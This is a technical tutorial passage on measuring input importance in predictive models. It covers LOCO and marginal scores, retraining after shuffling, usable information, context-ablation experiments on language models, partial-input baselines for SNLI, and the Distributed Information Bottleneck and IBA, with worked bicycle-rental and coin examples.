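$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = R^*_{-j} - R^*_{\text{all}}, \qquad \mathrm{Marginal}_j = R^*_{\varnothing} - R^*_{\{j\}}$$

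In the bicycle example, the LOCO target for temperature is 620. Suppose forecasting the same number for every hour has a loss of 8,000, and the best forecast from temperature alone has a loss of 4,500. The marginal importance of temperature is then the difference, 3,500. The LOCO target is much smaller because the hour and the season already provide most of the information about rentals that temperature does.

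The right score depends on the decision. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) recommended the LOCO target for deciding whether to collect one more measurement. They recommended marginal importance for screening a long list of variables, or for finding a cheap substitute when the full set is unavailable.

An input's LOCO score can exceed its marginal importance. In the earlier example of two fair coins and an outcome that depends on whether they differ, each coin has a marginal importance of zero and a LOCO score of 1 bit. The LOCO scores add up to 2 bits, although the outcome has an entropy of only 1 bit, so they are not shares of a total.

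Both scores can also miss a useful input. Suppose the model receives a copy of the first coin as a third input. The first coin is still uninformative by itself, and leaving it out no longer reduces performance because the copy remains. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) lists cases like this for studies of how a treatment's effect varies between patients, along with the better-known problem that LOCO scores shrink when inputs are strongly correlated.

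One remedy is to consider every subset of the components. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines a Shapley value from the best achievable performance with each subset, rather than from the outputs of one fixed model. With two coins and no copy, each coin would score ½ bit, and the scores would add up to the 1 bit available. But this method requires a separate model for each subset, and 12 components have 4,096 subsets.

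### Shuffling a component before training

A model can exclude an input component even if that component's column stays in the training data. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) describes the reduced model as the best function whose output never changes when only the excluded components change. Training on data with a shuffled column should produce roughly such a function, because the shuffled values no longer predict anything.

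*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes a method called *permute-and-relearn*. An analyst shuffles one component's values among the training examples, trains a new model on the result, and compares its loss with that of a model trained on the original data. Ordinary permutation importance shuffles the values only after training, so the model still relies on the component even though its values have become meaningless. A model trained on the shuffled values can learn to rely on other components instead.

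Shuffling has an advantage over deletion because it keeps the number of inputs the same. A random forest, for example, usually considers a random selection of inputs at each split, so deleting a column can slightly change how the trees grow. Hooker and Mentch noted that keeping the column makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

They applied both kinds of shuffling to random forests trained on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation importance, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the forest. The original forest had learned to use temperature, but a forest retrained without that information could predict almost as well. They pointed out that an analyst who used ordinary permutation to choose inputs might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which would have made any later model worse.

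In a simulation with known relationships, Hooker and Mentch also compared deleting an input, shuffling it, and replacing it with random values consistent with the other inputs, retraining the model each time. All three methods ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. So the choice of method seems to matter less than the decision to retrain.

### Error bars

A measured LOCO score varies with the examples in the test set and with the details of training. The variation from the test set is easier to estimate. For each test example, the analyst subtracts the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss, then averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$ over $n$ examples, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the bicycle models give an average difference of 700 over 400 test hours, with a standard deviation of 4,000.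 The standard error is then 200, and the 95% confidence interval is about 308 to 1,092.

This calculation relies on the estimate being approximately normally distributed in large samples, a result that *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) adapts to LOCO from a more general theorem. The calculation also relies on held-out data, so *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) fits both models on one sample and scores them on another. If an analyst fitted and scored the models on the same examples, the full model might look better just because its extra column gave it more chance patterns to fit.

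A few very large errors can dominate an average, so *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) defines a second version of LOCO that uses the median increase in error. This version's confidence intervals remain valid under weaker assumptions.

Testing whether a component has no importance at all is hard. The true score cannot be negative, so zero is the lowest possible value. If a component is useless, the two ideal models are identical and their losses are equal on every example. The quantity that normally determines the width of the confidence interval is then zero, and the usual approximation fails. Morzywołek and colleagues described a common workaround, splitting the sample. For instance, an analyst can estimate the two losses on separate groups of examples, so that the difference still varies when the models are the same. This makes the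 test more conservative, so it is more likely to miss a component with a small effect.

The interval from 308 to 1,092 concerns two particular fitted models, so it does not show what would happen if the city collected another year of data or a neural network started training from different random parameters. To find out, analysts repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds or resampled data and report the spread of the results. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) distinguishes two main approaches to uncertainty in importance scores. One calculates how much each observation influences the estimate, and the other uses methods similar to the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on resampled data.

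Repeating the training does not remove an error that is the same in every run. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, for example, tuned each algorithm's settings once with all the inputs and reused them for the reduced models, which saved a great deal of computation. They acknowledged that settings suited to the full model may not suit a reduced one. A mismatch would inflate the missing component's score in every run.

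### Usable information

The best achievable risk has so far meant the best that any model can achieve, but no real model can find every pattern. In the coin example, whether the coins are informative depends on who or what is using them. The two coins completely determine the outcome, but a linear classifier cannot learn the rule "the coins differ" and does no better than guessing, however much data it has. A small neural network can learn the rule easily.

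Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence part of the definition. They started with a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of models that the predictor is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain design. A model $f$ in the family takes an input $x$, or the empty input $\varnothing$, and gives a probability to each possible outcome $y$. The *usable information* in $X$ about $Y$, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in the lowest achievable log loss when the models receive $X$:

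$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)} - \underbrace{\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]}_{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)}$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that models in the family can reach or approach. In the coin example, both terms are 1 bit for the linear classifiers, so the usable information is 0. For the neural networks, the second term is 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

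Xu and colleagues required that the family allow a model to ignore its input, which a neural network can do by setting the weights on the input to zero. This requirement guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a model with a useless input can make the same predictions it would have made without one.

*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) uses a password to illustrate how usable information differs from Shannon information. Websites often store a password as a hash, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a language model has to continue the text "The user's password is", and an earlier sentence gives the hash. A password of 12 random characters from a 94-symbol keyboard has about 79 bits of entropy. A long hash would carry nearly all of those bits,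 since a predictor with unlimited time could try every password until one matched. But no known efficient predictor can learn anything about the password from the hash, so the usable information is effectively zero. A language model trained with the hash would predict the password no better than one trained without it.

Processing an input can never increase its Shannon information, but it can increase its usable information. Xu and colleagues gave the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the plain text but far less usable information for any realistic reader, so decrypting it creates usable information. Similarly, a neural network can turn pixels into features from which a simple classifier can name an object. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that usable information also has a direction.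 Predicting a hash from its password is easy, but the reverse is practically impossible.

### LOCO as conditional usable information

Usable information in a single component is marginal importance under log loss, with the family $\mathcal{V}$ in place of all possible models. LOCO requires a version that takes the other components into account. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, defined the conditional usable information in $X$, given that the models already have $B$, as

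$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X)$$

Now let $X$ be the component $X_j$ and let $B$ be all the others, $X_{-j}$. The first term becomes the best log loss that the family can achieve without component $j$, and the second becomes the best it can achieve with everything:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X_j \to Y \mid X_{-j}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X_{-j}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \mathrm{LOCO}_j$$

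So LOCO under log loss is conditional usable information, measured in bits. If the family includes the ideal predictors, it equals the conditional mutual information. Ewald and colleagues proved a related result for ideal models. Under log loss, LOCO is nonzero exactly when the component has some information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. Under squared error, LOCO can be zero even when the component has such information. For example, a festival might make bicycle rentals less predictable without changing their average. Knowing about the festival would then improve a forecast that gives a probability to each possible number of rentals, but not a forecast of the average.

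Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured both kinds of usable information on social media posts that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The family was BERT, a neural network for text that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for each measurement. The full posts contained 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. Deleting everything except 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits. The researchers suspected that these words might only reveal whether a post was positive or negative in tone. But when they gave the models the tone as well, the words still added 0.482 bits, so the words were informative for some reason other than tone.

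Comparing models trained on each input alone can hide what one input adds to the other. Hewitt and colleagues studied the internal representations of language models, where researchers often compare how well a simple classifier predicts a word's part of speech from a representation and from the word's identity alone. A representation that contained only the information needed to resolve ambiguous cases, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, would score worse than the word's identity because most words are not ambiguous, even though it would supply exactly the information the word's identity lacks. Training one classifier on the word's identity and another on the identity and representation together, then comparing their scores, shows what the representation adds.

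Estimating usable information takes only two models, one with the input in question and one without it. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, and that their bound on the error is tighter for simpler families of models. Overfitting is a serious concern with flexible families. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for 10 passes through a dataset. By the end, accuracy on held-out examples had fallen only slightly from its peak, but the estimate of usable information was at its lowest for all four. The models still gave the most probability to the correct label, but less than before, and log loss, unlike accuracy, reflects that drop. An analyst who trains too long will therefore underestimate the information in the input.

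### Language models trained on scrambled text

O'Connor and Andreas used this framework to study what language models gain from a long context. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, which are its context. Longer contexts improved the predictions of models at the time, but nobody knew whether the models used the meaning of distant sentences or just their vocabulary.

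Each of their models received up to 512 recent tokens, which the researchers never altered. The models differed in what they received of the 512 tokens before those. One model received them intact, another received none, and each of the others received them shuffled or with some removed. All of the models used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers trained each one from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, and tested it on about 218,000 other words. They averaged each result over two training runs from different random starting points, and did roughly 100 runs in total.

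For an alteration $f$, they calculated the *ablated information*, the share of the benefit from the older tokens that the alteration removed:

$$\mathcal{A}(f) = \frac{L_f - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

$L_f$ is the log loss of the model trained and tested with the altered tokens, $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the intact tokens, and $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without the older tokens. The denominator is the conditional usable information in the older tokens, given the recent ones. Suppose the losses were 4.30 bits with no older tokens, 4.20 with intact ones and 4.24 with shuffled ones. Shuffling would have removed 0.04 of the 0.10 bits of usable information, or 40%.

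The researchers reported separate results for two distances. In the mid-range condition, the models predicted the first 256 tokens after the altered text. In the long-range condition, they predicted the next 256, so they always had at least 256 intact tokens of context.

| Alteration to the older tokens | Information removed, mid-range | Information removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
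| Divide the text into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace the text with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Shuffling all the words removed much more information than shuffling within small groups, so the models benefited more from knowing which words had occurred near each other than from knowing their exact order. Shuffling within three-word groups, which can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", removed only 14% of the information in the mid-range condition. Replacing the older tokens with earlier text from the same article removed more than half of the benefit at both distances, so the models also gained more than a general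 sense of the topic.

Deleting words had surprisingly little effect. In the mid-range condition, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the information, and keeping the nouns and verbs removed 13%. Keeping only function words, such as "the" and "of", removed considerably more. (The paper's abstract puts the loss below 15% for keeping only nouns and for shuffling words within sentences. Its results section gives 20% for nouns at mid-range, and 55% for shuffling within sentences at long range.)

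In the long-range condition, keeping only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) gave better predictions than the intact text. An ideal model would do at least as well with the intact text, because it could learn to ignore the function words. O'Connor and Andreas attributed the improvement to overfitting. The model's perplexity, a measure of error derived from log loss, was roughly 11% worse on held-out text than on the training text, and the content words alone may have contained fewer chance patterns to memorise. They then replaced the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back, which increased the usable information by 0.2% at mid-range and reduced it by 0.6% at long range. They considered the result consistent with overfitting, but had not tested that explanation directly.

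These percentages are shares of a small improvement. O'Connor and Andreas reported that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by about 4%, which is roughly 0.06 bits per token. The models made most of their predictions from recent words, which stayed in order throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the exact wording of distant text added little to these models' predictions, but not that word order in general is unimportant.

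### The same alterations without retraining

O'Connor and Andreas then repeated several of the alterations on a fixed model. They trained it on ordinary text, sometimes replacing part of the older context with blank padding tokens so that the model would be used to them. They shuffled or deleted words only during testing.

Shuffling words within three-word groups, and shuffling such groups within sentences, did the least damage at mid-range, and both had also removed little information with retraining. But without retraining, deleting words increased the loss substantially, even when retraining had shown that the deletions removed little or no usable information. A model trained on complete sentences had no long strings of nouns and verbs in its training data and predicted badly when given one, although a model trained on such strings could use them almost as well as the original text.

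The fixed-model test is still useful for predicting how a deployed language model will react to damaged text. But an analyst who used it to find out which words carried information would have concluded that function words in distant text were important, although they were not important in the retrained models.

These models are old and small by current standards. Their contexts were at most 1,024 tokens in the main experiments, though O'Connor and Andreas reached largely the same conclusions when they altered 1,024 older tokens instead of 512. They did not know whether their results reflected a limitation of the models or a property of English. They also cautioned that summarising a document or answering questions about it might depend on different information. A larger model might use details of syntax that these models could not, because which information is usable depends on the family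 of models.

Later researchers have applied the measure to other problems. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to test datasets, mostly by fine-tuning the language model T5 with and without the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts it because it puts many kinds of comparison on a common scale of bits.

### Partial-input baselines

Training without part of the input can also reveal a flaw in a dataset. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music" and contradicts "The stage is empty". Answering correctly should require both sentences. A *partial-input baseline* tests whether it does by training a model on only one of them.

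Ethayarajh and colleagues trained BERT on several altered versions of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). The table gives the average usable information for each correct answer, in bits. If the three possible answers were equally common, a model that always predicted the correct one with certainty would reach about 1.58 bits.

| Input to the model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
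|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Only the hypothesis | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the premise | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Only words that occur in both sentences | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provided nearly half as much information as both sentences together. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness and traced it to *annotation artefacts*, accidental patterns left by the people who wrote the examples. For example, people who write many contradictions may keep making the same small changes to the premise. A model can learn these habits and score well without comparing the two sentences. Word order also made little difference, although it should often affect whether one sentence follows from another.

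The scores in the table are averages of a score for individual examples, called *pointwise* $\mathcal{V}$*-information*:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

The model $g'$ is trained with the input and $g$ is trained without it. If $g$ gives the correct answer a probability of ⅓ and $g'$ gives it ⅔, the input has contributed 1 bit. A negative score means that the recorded answer got a lower probability with the input than without it, sometimes because that answer is wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed." had one of the lowest scores. The annotators had marked it ungrammatical, but the researchers thought it might be acceptable. The scores were fairly stable on SNLI, with correlations above 0.85 between training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

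To find which individual words acted as shortcuts, Ethayarajh and colleagues stopped retraining, because it would have required a new model for every word. Instead, they deleted each word from the test examples and recorded how much the existing model's loss rose. This method is post hoc, and its scores can include the effect of giving a model sentences with a missing word.

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the full input relies on it. A model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis may have learned to compare them properly. A researcher would have to study that model to find out, perhaps by changing only the premise in a way that changes the correct answer.

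The failure of a partial-input baseline is even easier to misread, because the dataset can still contain shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned in 2019. Suppose the hypothesis in a dataset ended with the last word of the premise if and only if the answer was entailment. A model given both sentences could identify every entailment by comparing two words, but a model given only one could not use the pattern and might do no better than chance. SNLI contains a milder pattern, since the words that occur in both sentences provide more than twice as much information about entailment as about neutral examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the simplest way to write an entailed sentence is to reuse words from the premise.

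## How does noise added during training measure importance in bits?

Deleting or shuffling a component removes all of its information at once, while adding noise can remove part of it. A slightly noisy thermometer still distinguishes warm mornings from cool ones, but a very noisy one is nearly useless. Information theory gives the number of bits that get through at any noise level. The Distributed Information Bottleneck passes each input component through a noisy channel and trains the model to predict as well as it can while penalizing every bit that gets through. The components that continue to transmit information longest as the penalty rises are the most useful for the prediction.

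### Noise and bits

Suppose a component $X$ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives $U = X + s\epsilon$ instead of $X$, where $\epsilon$ is independent noise with the same distribution and $s$ is its standard deviation after scaling. The information that $U$ carries about $X$ is

$$I(U;X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{s^2}\right)$$

With $s = 1$, the noise is as strong as the signal, and $U$ carries 0.5 bits about $X$. With $s = 0.1$, it carries 3.33 bits. The best possible estimate of $X$ from $U$ has an average squared error of $2^{-2R}$, where $R$ is the number of bits, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

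### One encoder for each component

The Distributed Information Bottleneck learns how much noise to put on each component. The version that Murphy and Bassett applied to the bicycle data works as follows:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, receives the value of one component and nothing else. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.
2. The program draws a random message $u_i$ from that distribution. (Each message was a list of eight numbers, with a mean and standard deviation for each.)
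3. A larger network receives the messages from all the components and makes the prediction. It can combine them in any way.
4. Training adjusts all of the networks together to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \beta \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(u_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,r(u_i)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the distribution of messages for the value $x_i$ is from a fixed reference distribution $r$, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a message of one number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence in bits is

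$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2}{2 \ln 2}$$

This is zero only if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If an encoder outputs that distribution for every value, its messages are pure noise and the prediction cannot depend on the component. To pass on any information, the encoder must give different values different distributions, which raises the penalty. The weight $\beta$ sets how much each bit adds to the training loss.

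The design comes from a problem in communications, where several sources, such as video cameras, have to compress their signals independently before sending them to one receiver. *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) uses it to find out which parts of an input a prediction needs. This requires a separate encoder for each part. In the earlier example of two coins and an outcome that depends on whether they differ, a single bottleneck on the whole input could compute the answer first and pass on only that one bit, and nobody could tell which coin the bit came from. With an encoder for each coin, neither encoder can compute the answer, so both coins have to be sent, which takes two bits.

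This method therefore counts bits of information about the inputs, whereas usable information counts bits about the outcome. The two coins together supply one bit of usable information, but a model needs two bits of information about the coins to get it.

The KL penalty is also only an upper bound on the information in the messages. It is exact when the pooled messages for all values follow the reference distribution. An encoder can meet this condition for a Gaussian component by rescaling its messages, but not for a coin. If the messages for heads and tails have means three standard deviations either side of zero, they carry about 0.99 bits about the coin, but the penalty is at least 1.66 bits. Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, called the penalty a rather poor estimate of the information. They trained with it but measured the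 information with tighter upper and lower bounds, which were about 0.01 bits apart. Their earlier results on bicycle data and other tables use the penalty itself, so they overstate the number of bits.

### How two components share the bits

Consider an outcome $y = 2x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Without any information the best prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 5. Uncertainty about $x_1$ accounts for 4 of this and uncertainty about $x_2$ for 1. With $R_1$ bits about the first component and $R_2$ about the second, the lowest possible error is

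$$4 \cdot 2^{-2R_1} + 2^{-2R_2}$$

One bit about $x_1$ cuts its part of the error from 4 to 1, while one bit about $x_2$ would cut its part only from 1 to 0.25. The first bit should therefore go entirely to $x_1$, which reduces the total error from 5 to 2. Each component then contributes an error of 1, so any further bits are best split evenly.

| Total bits | Bits about $x_1$ | Bits about $x_2$ | Squared error |
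|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.008 |

The last row shows why the bits at a single point are a poor importance score. At nine bits the components have almost equal shares, although leaving out $x_1$ would raise the error by 4 and leaving out $x_2$ would raise it by only 1. The shares are close because a precise prediction needs a precise value of every relevant component, even a minor one. The difference in importance shows up in the order in which the components start to receive bits and in how much the error falls as they do.

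With squared error as the prediction loss, a bit is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least $\beta$. In the same example, no information gets through when $\beta$ is above about 5.5. Between 5.5 and 1.4, the model uses only $x_1$. Below 1.4 it uses both inputs, and at about 0.35 it reaches the three-bit split in the table.

### From all the information to none in one run

Murphy and Bassett trained one model and gradually raised $\beta$, rather than training a separate model for each value. On the bicycle data, $\beta$ rose from 0.00002 to 2 over 100,000 training steps, increasing by a constant factor at each step. At first, the penalty is too weak to hinder the network from learning the relationship. By the end, the penalty has removed all of the information, and the network makes the same prediction for every input.

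During training, the program records the prediction error and the number of bits from each component. Plotting error against total bits gives a curve that runs from an uninformed model on the left to an essentially unrestricted one on the right. A little extra information improves the predictions a lot where the curve is steep, but not much where it is flat. A second set of curves on the same plot gives the bits from each component, showing which components the model uses first and where it starts using others.

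Each point on the curve represents a model that has had the chance to adapt to its noise, so the method is a form of training on degraded inputs, although the weights carry over from one noise level to the next. $\beta$ must change slowly enough for the network to adapt. In their 2024 experiments on logic circuits, Murphy and Bassett found that the length of the sweep made little difference above about 50,000 steps.

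### Which values can the model tell apart?

A bit about the hour of the day could separate day from night or commuting times from the rest. To find out which distinctions the model has kept, an analyst can compare the messages for each pair of values. Murphy and Bassett used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(p, q) = \int \sqrt{p(u)\,q(u)}\;du$$

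The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. For two single-number messages with the same noise, it is about 0.61 when the means are two standard deviations apart and about 0.01 when they are six apart. If the coefficient is 1 for 2 a.m. and 3 a.m., the rest of the network receives the same distribution of messages for both hours, so swapping them has no effect on its predictions.

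The coefficients can be arranged in a *distinguishability matrix*, a grid with a row and a column for each value. Suppose a component has four equally likely values, a, b, c and d. One bit could fully separate a and b from c and d, while leaving the values within each pair indistinguishable. One bit could also leave many pairs partly distinguishable, which no yes-or-no question can reproduce. The bicycle model treated the days of the week in this second way, separating weekends from working days most clearly and other pairs of days to varying degrees.

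With two bits, the bicycle model made only coarse distinctions of time and temperature. At four bits, it also used whether the day was a working day and distinguished the evening commute from the morning one. By 16 bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour and distinguished temperatures more finely.

### Finding the important inputs of a logic circuit

Murphy and Bassett first tested the method on a circuit with ten inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs reached the output through AND, OR and XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ). The network received examples of inputs and outputs but not the wiring. Ten inputs have only 1,024 combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much information every subset of inputs had about the output.

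As $\beta$ rose, the model dropped inputs 4 and 5 first and kept input 3 the longest. Input 3 passes through the fewest gates before the output. The next simplest approximation that lasted for a significant part of the sweep also used inputs 6, 8, 9 and 10, which all pass through the same late XOR gate. In the 2022 experiment, every subset the model used was the most informative of its size. The 2024 paper, which used the tighter bounds on a ten-input circuit, claims only that the sweep found a majority of the most informative subsets. A sweep is therefore a good way to search for informative combinations, but it may not find the best one of each size.

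The 2024 paper also compares the method with Shapley values on six smaller circuits. Murphy and Bassett calculated the Shapley values from the information in every subset of inputs. In all six circuits, the Shapley values and the bottleneck ranked the inputs in the same order. Logistic regression, which can only add up the effects of the inputs, captured less than 0.2 bits about the output in four of the circuits because of their XOR gates.

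The sweep gave more detail than the Shapley values about how inputs work together. One circuit had three inputs and only XOR gates, so its output could not be predicted from any two inputs. The three Shapley values were equal, as they would also be if each input helped separately by the same amount. The curve from the sweep ruled that out because it rose slowly at first, since the model needed substantial information about all three inputs before it could predict much.

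The model also did better with partial information than with any selection of whole inputs that used the same number of bits. In the two-coin example, knowing one coin exactly takes one bit and reveals nothing about whether the coins differ. Reports on both coins that are each correct 90% of the time take about 1.06 bits in total, and together they provide about 0.32 bits about whether the coins differ.

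The results depend on how the analyst divides the input. In another 2022 experiment, Murphy and Bassett used the method to predict the colour at each point of the *Mona Lisa* from its position. When they split position into horizontal and vertical components, the vertical one kept its information longer. They then described the same positions by their distances from four fixed points, and by projections onto six axes, and each description produced a different series of simplified pictures. A claim that vertical position matters more therefore assumes that position is divided into vertical and horizontal parts.

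### Bicycle rentals and other tables

Murphy and Bassett compared their method's accuracy with that of other models, because a method that hampers prediction would be a poor guide to what the inputs can predict. They used five datasets: Bikeshare (bicycle rentals), Wine (quality scores), MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III (hospital records), and Microsoft (search result ranking).

| Model | How inputs can combine | Bikeshare (RMSE) | Wine (RMSE) | MIMIC-II (AUC, %) | MIMIC-III (AUC, %) | Microsoft (MSE) |
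|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | Separate effects added together | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.591 |
| NODE-GA²M | In pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.562 |
| LassoNet | Freely | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.567 |
| NODE | Freely | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 0.557 |
| Distributed Information Bottleneck | Freely | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 0.579 |

RMSE is the root mean squared error and MSE is the mean squared error, so lower is better for both. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so higher is better.

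On Bikeshare, the bottleneck model's error was 38.0, close to the 36.2 of NODE, the best unrestricted model in the comparison, and the difference was within the reported variation. The bottleneck model had the best average on both Wine and MIMIC-II, though its lead on MIMIC-II was negligible. On MIMIC-III it did worse than NAM, which cannot represent interactions. Its information curves for MIMIC-III are therefore a weaker guide to what the hospital data contain, since a better model might use other measurements.

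The bicycle model needed only about four bits of information in total to predict as well as NAM, a neural network that received all 12 components in full. NAM learns a separate effect for each component and adds the effects up, so it cannot, for instance, treat 8 a.m. differently on working days and at weekends. This inability to combine inputs seems to cause most of its error of about 100 rentals.

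LassoNet is a closer comparison because it also gradually restricts the inputs during training. It penalizes the weights on each component and drops whole components as the penalty rises. On Bikeshare, the Distributed Information Bottleneck achieved most of its accuracy with a few bits, mainly about the hour. LassoNet improved only after it had included several whole components. The hour has 24 values, so it contains up to 4.6 bits, and LassoNet can only keep or drop all of them together.

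A few bits are not always enough for good predictions. Predicting well required information from many components at once in a dataset that relates the levels of 77 proteins in mice to eight experimental groups, and in MIMIC-II, which has 17 patient measurements.

Murphy and Bassett warned that the results are easy to over-interpret. People tend to read a bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a learned bit may be a blend of many partial distinctions. The matrices also don't show how the model uses a distinction. They show that the model can distinguish the evening commute from the morning one, but not which has more rentals or by how much. An additive model such as NAM shows that effect directly, but its effects can mislead when inputs interact. On the bicycle data, NAM gave temperature and apparent temperature contradictory effects, presumably because of interactions it could not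 represent. Murphy and Bassett recommended using the bottleneck alongside other methods, for example to choose a smaller set of components for a model whose effects are easier to read.

### Noise in a frozen network

The same idea can be turned into a post hoc method by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, added noise inside image classifiers that had already finished training. Their method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), works at an intermediate layer, where the network represents the image as a grid of features. It replaces each feature $R$ with a mixture

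$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same mean and variance as that feature has across many images. If $\lambda = 1$, the feature passes through unchanged, and if $\lambda = 0$, only noise gets through. For each image, the program starts with $\lambda$ close to 1 everywhere and takes ten optimisation steps to minimise

$$\text{classification loss} + \beta \times \text{information in } Z \text{ about } R$$

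The search adds as much noise as it can while keeping the classification. Adding up the bits at each location and enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a saliency map in bits per pixel. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces had up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree had almost none. A second version trains another network to predict $\lambda$, so a new image needs no search, but it generally scored lower in tests.

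The formula for the bits again gives an upper limit. For a typical feature that is half signal and half noise, it gives 0.64 bits on average, whereas the first formula in this section, with $s = 1$, gives 0.5. An overestimate is safe in one respect, because if the upper limit is zero in some region, no information from that region gets through. The network can still classify the image without it, and Schulz and colleagues presented this as a guarantee that the region is not necessary for the decision.

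The guarantee is limited because, as they pointed out, the network might still use the region when there is no noise. If a picture contains two dogs, the search can keep one and cover the other with noise, although the unaltered network may respond to both. Random variation in the search can also change the map slightly between runs.

The researchers compared IBA with ten other methods on two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test used 11,849 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. If the box contained $n$ pixels, the researchers counted how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. On ResNet-50 the share was 62% for IBA, 47% for the best of the other methods and 17% for random scores. This shows that IBA locates objects well, but a network may be using the background instead. The researchers gave the example of a map that highlights the tracks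 instead of the train, which could be a mistake in the map or could accurately show how the network recognises trains.

### What changes when the weights cannot adapt

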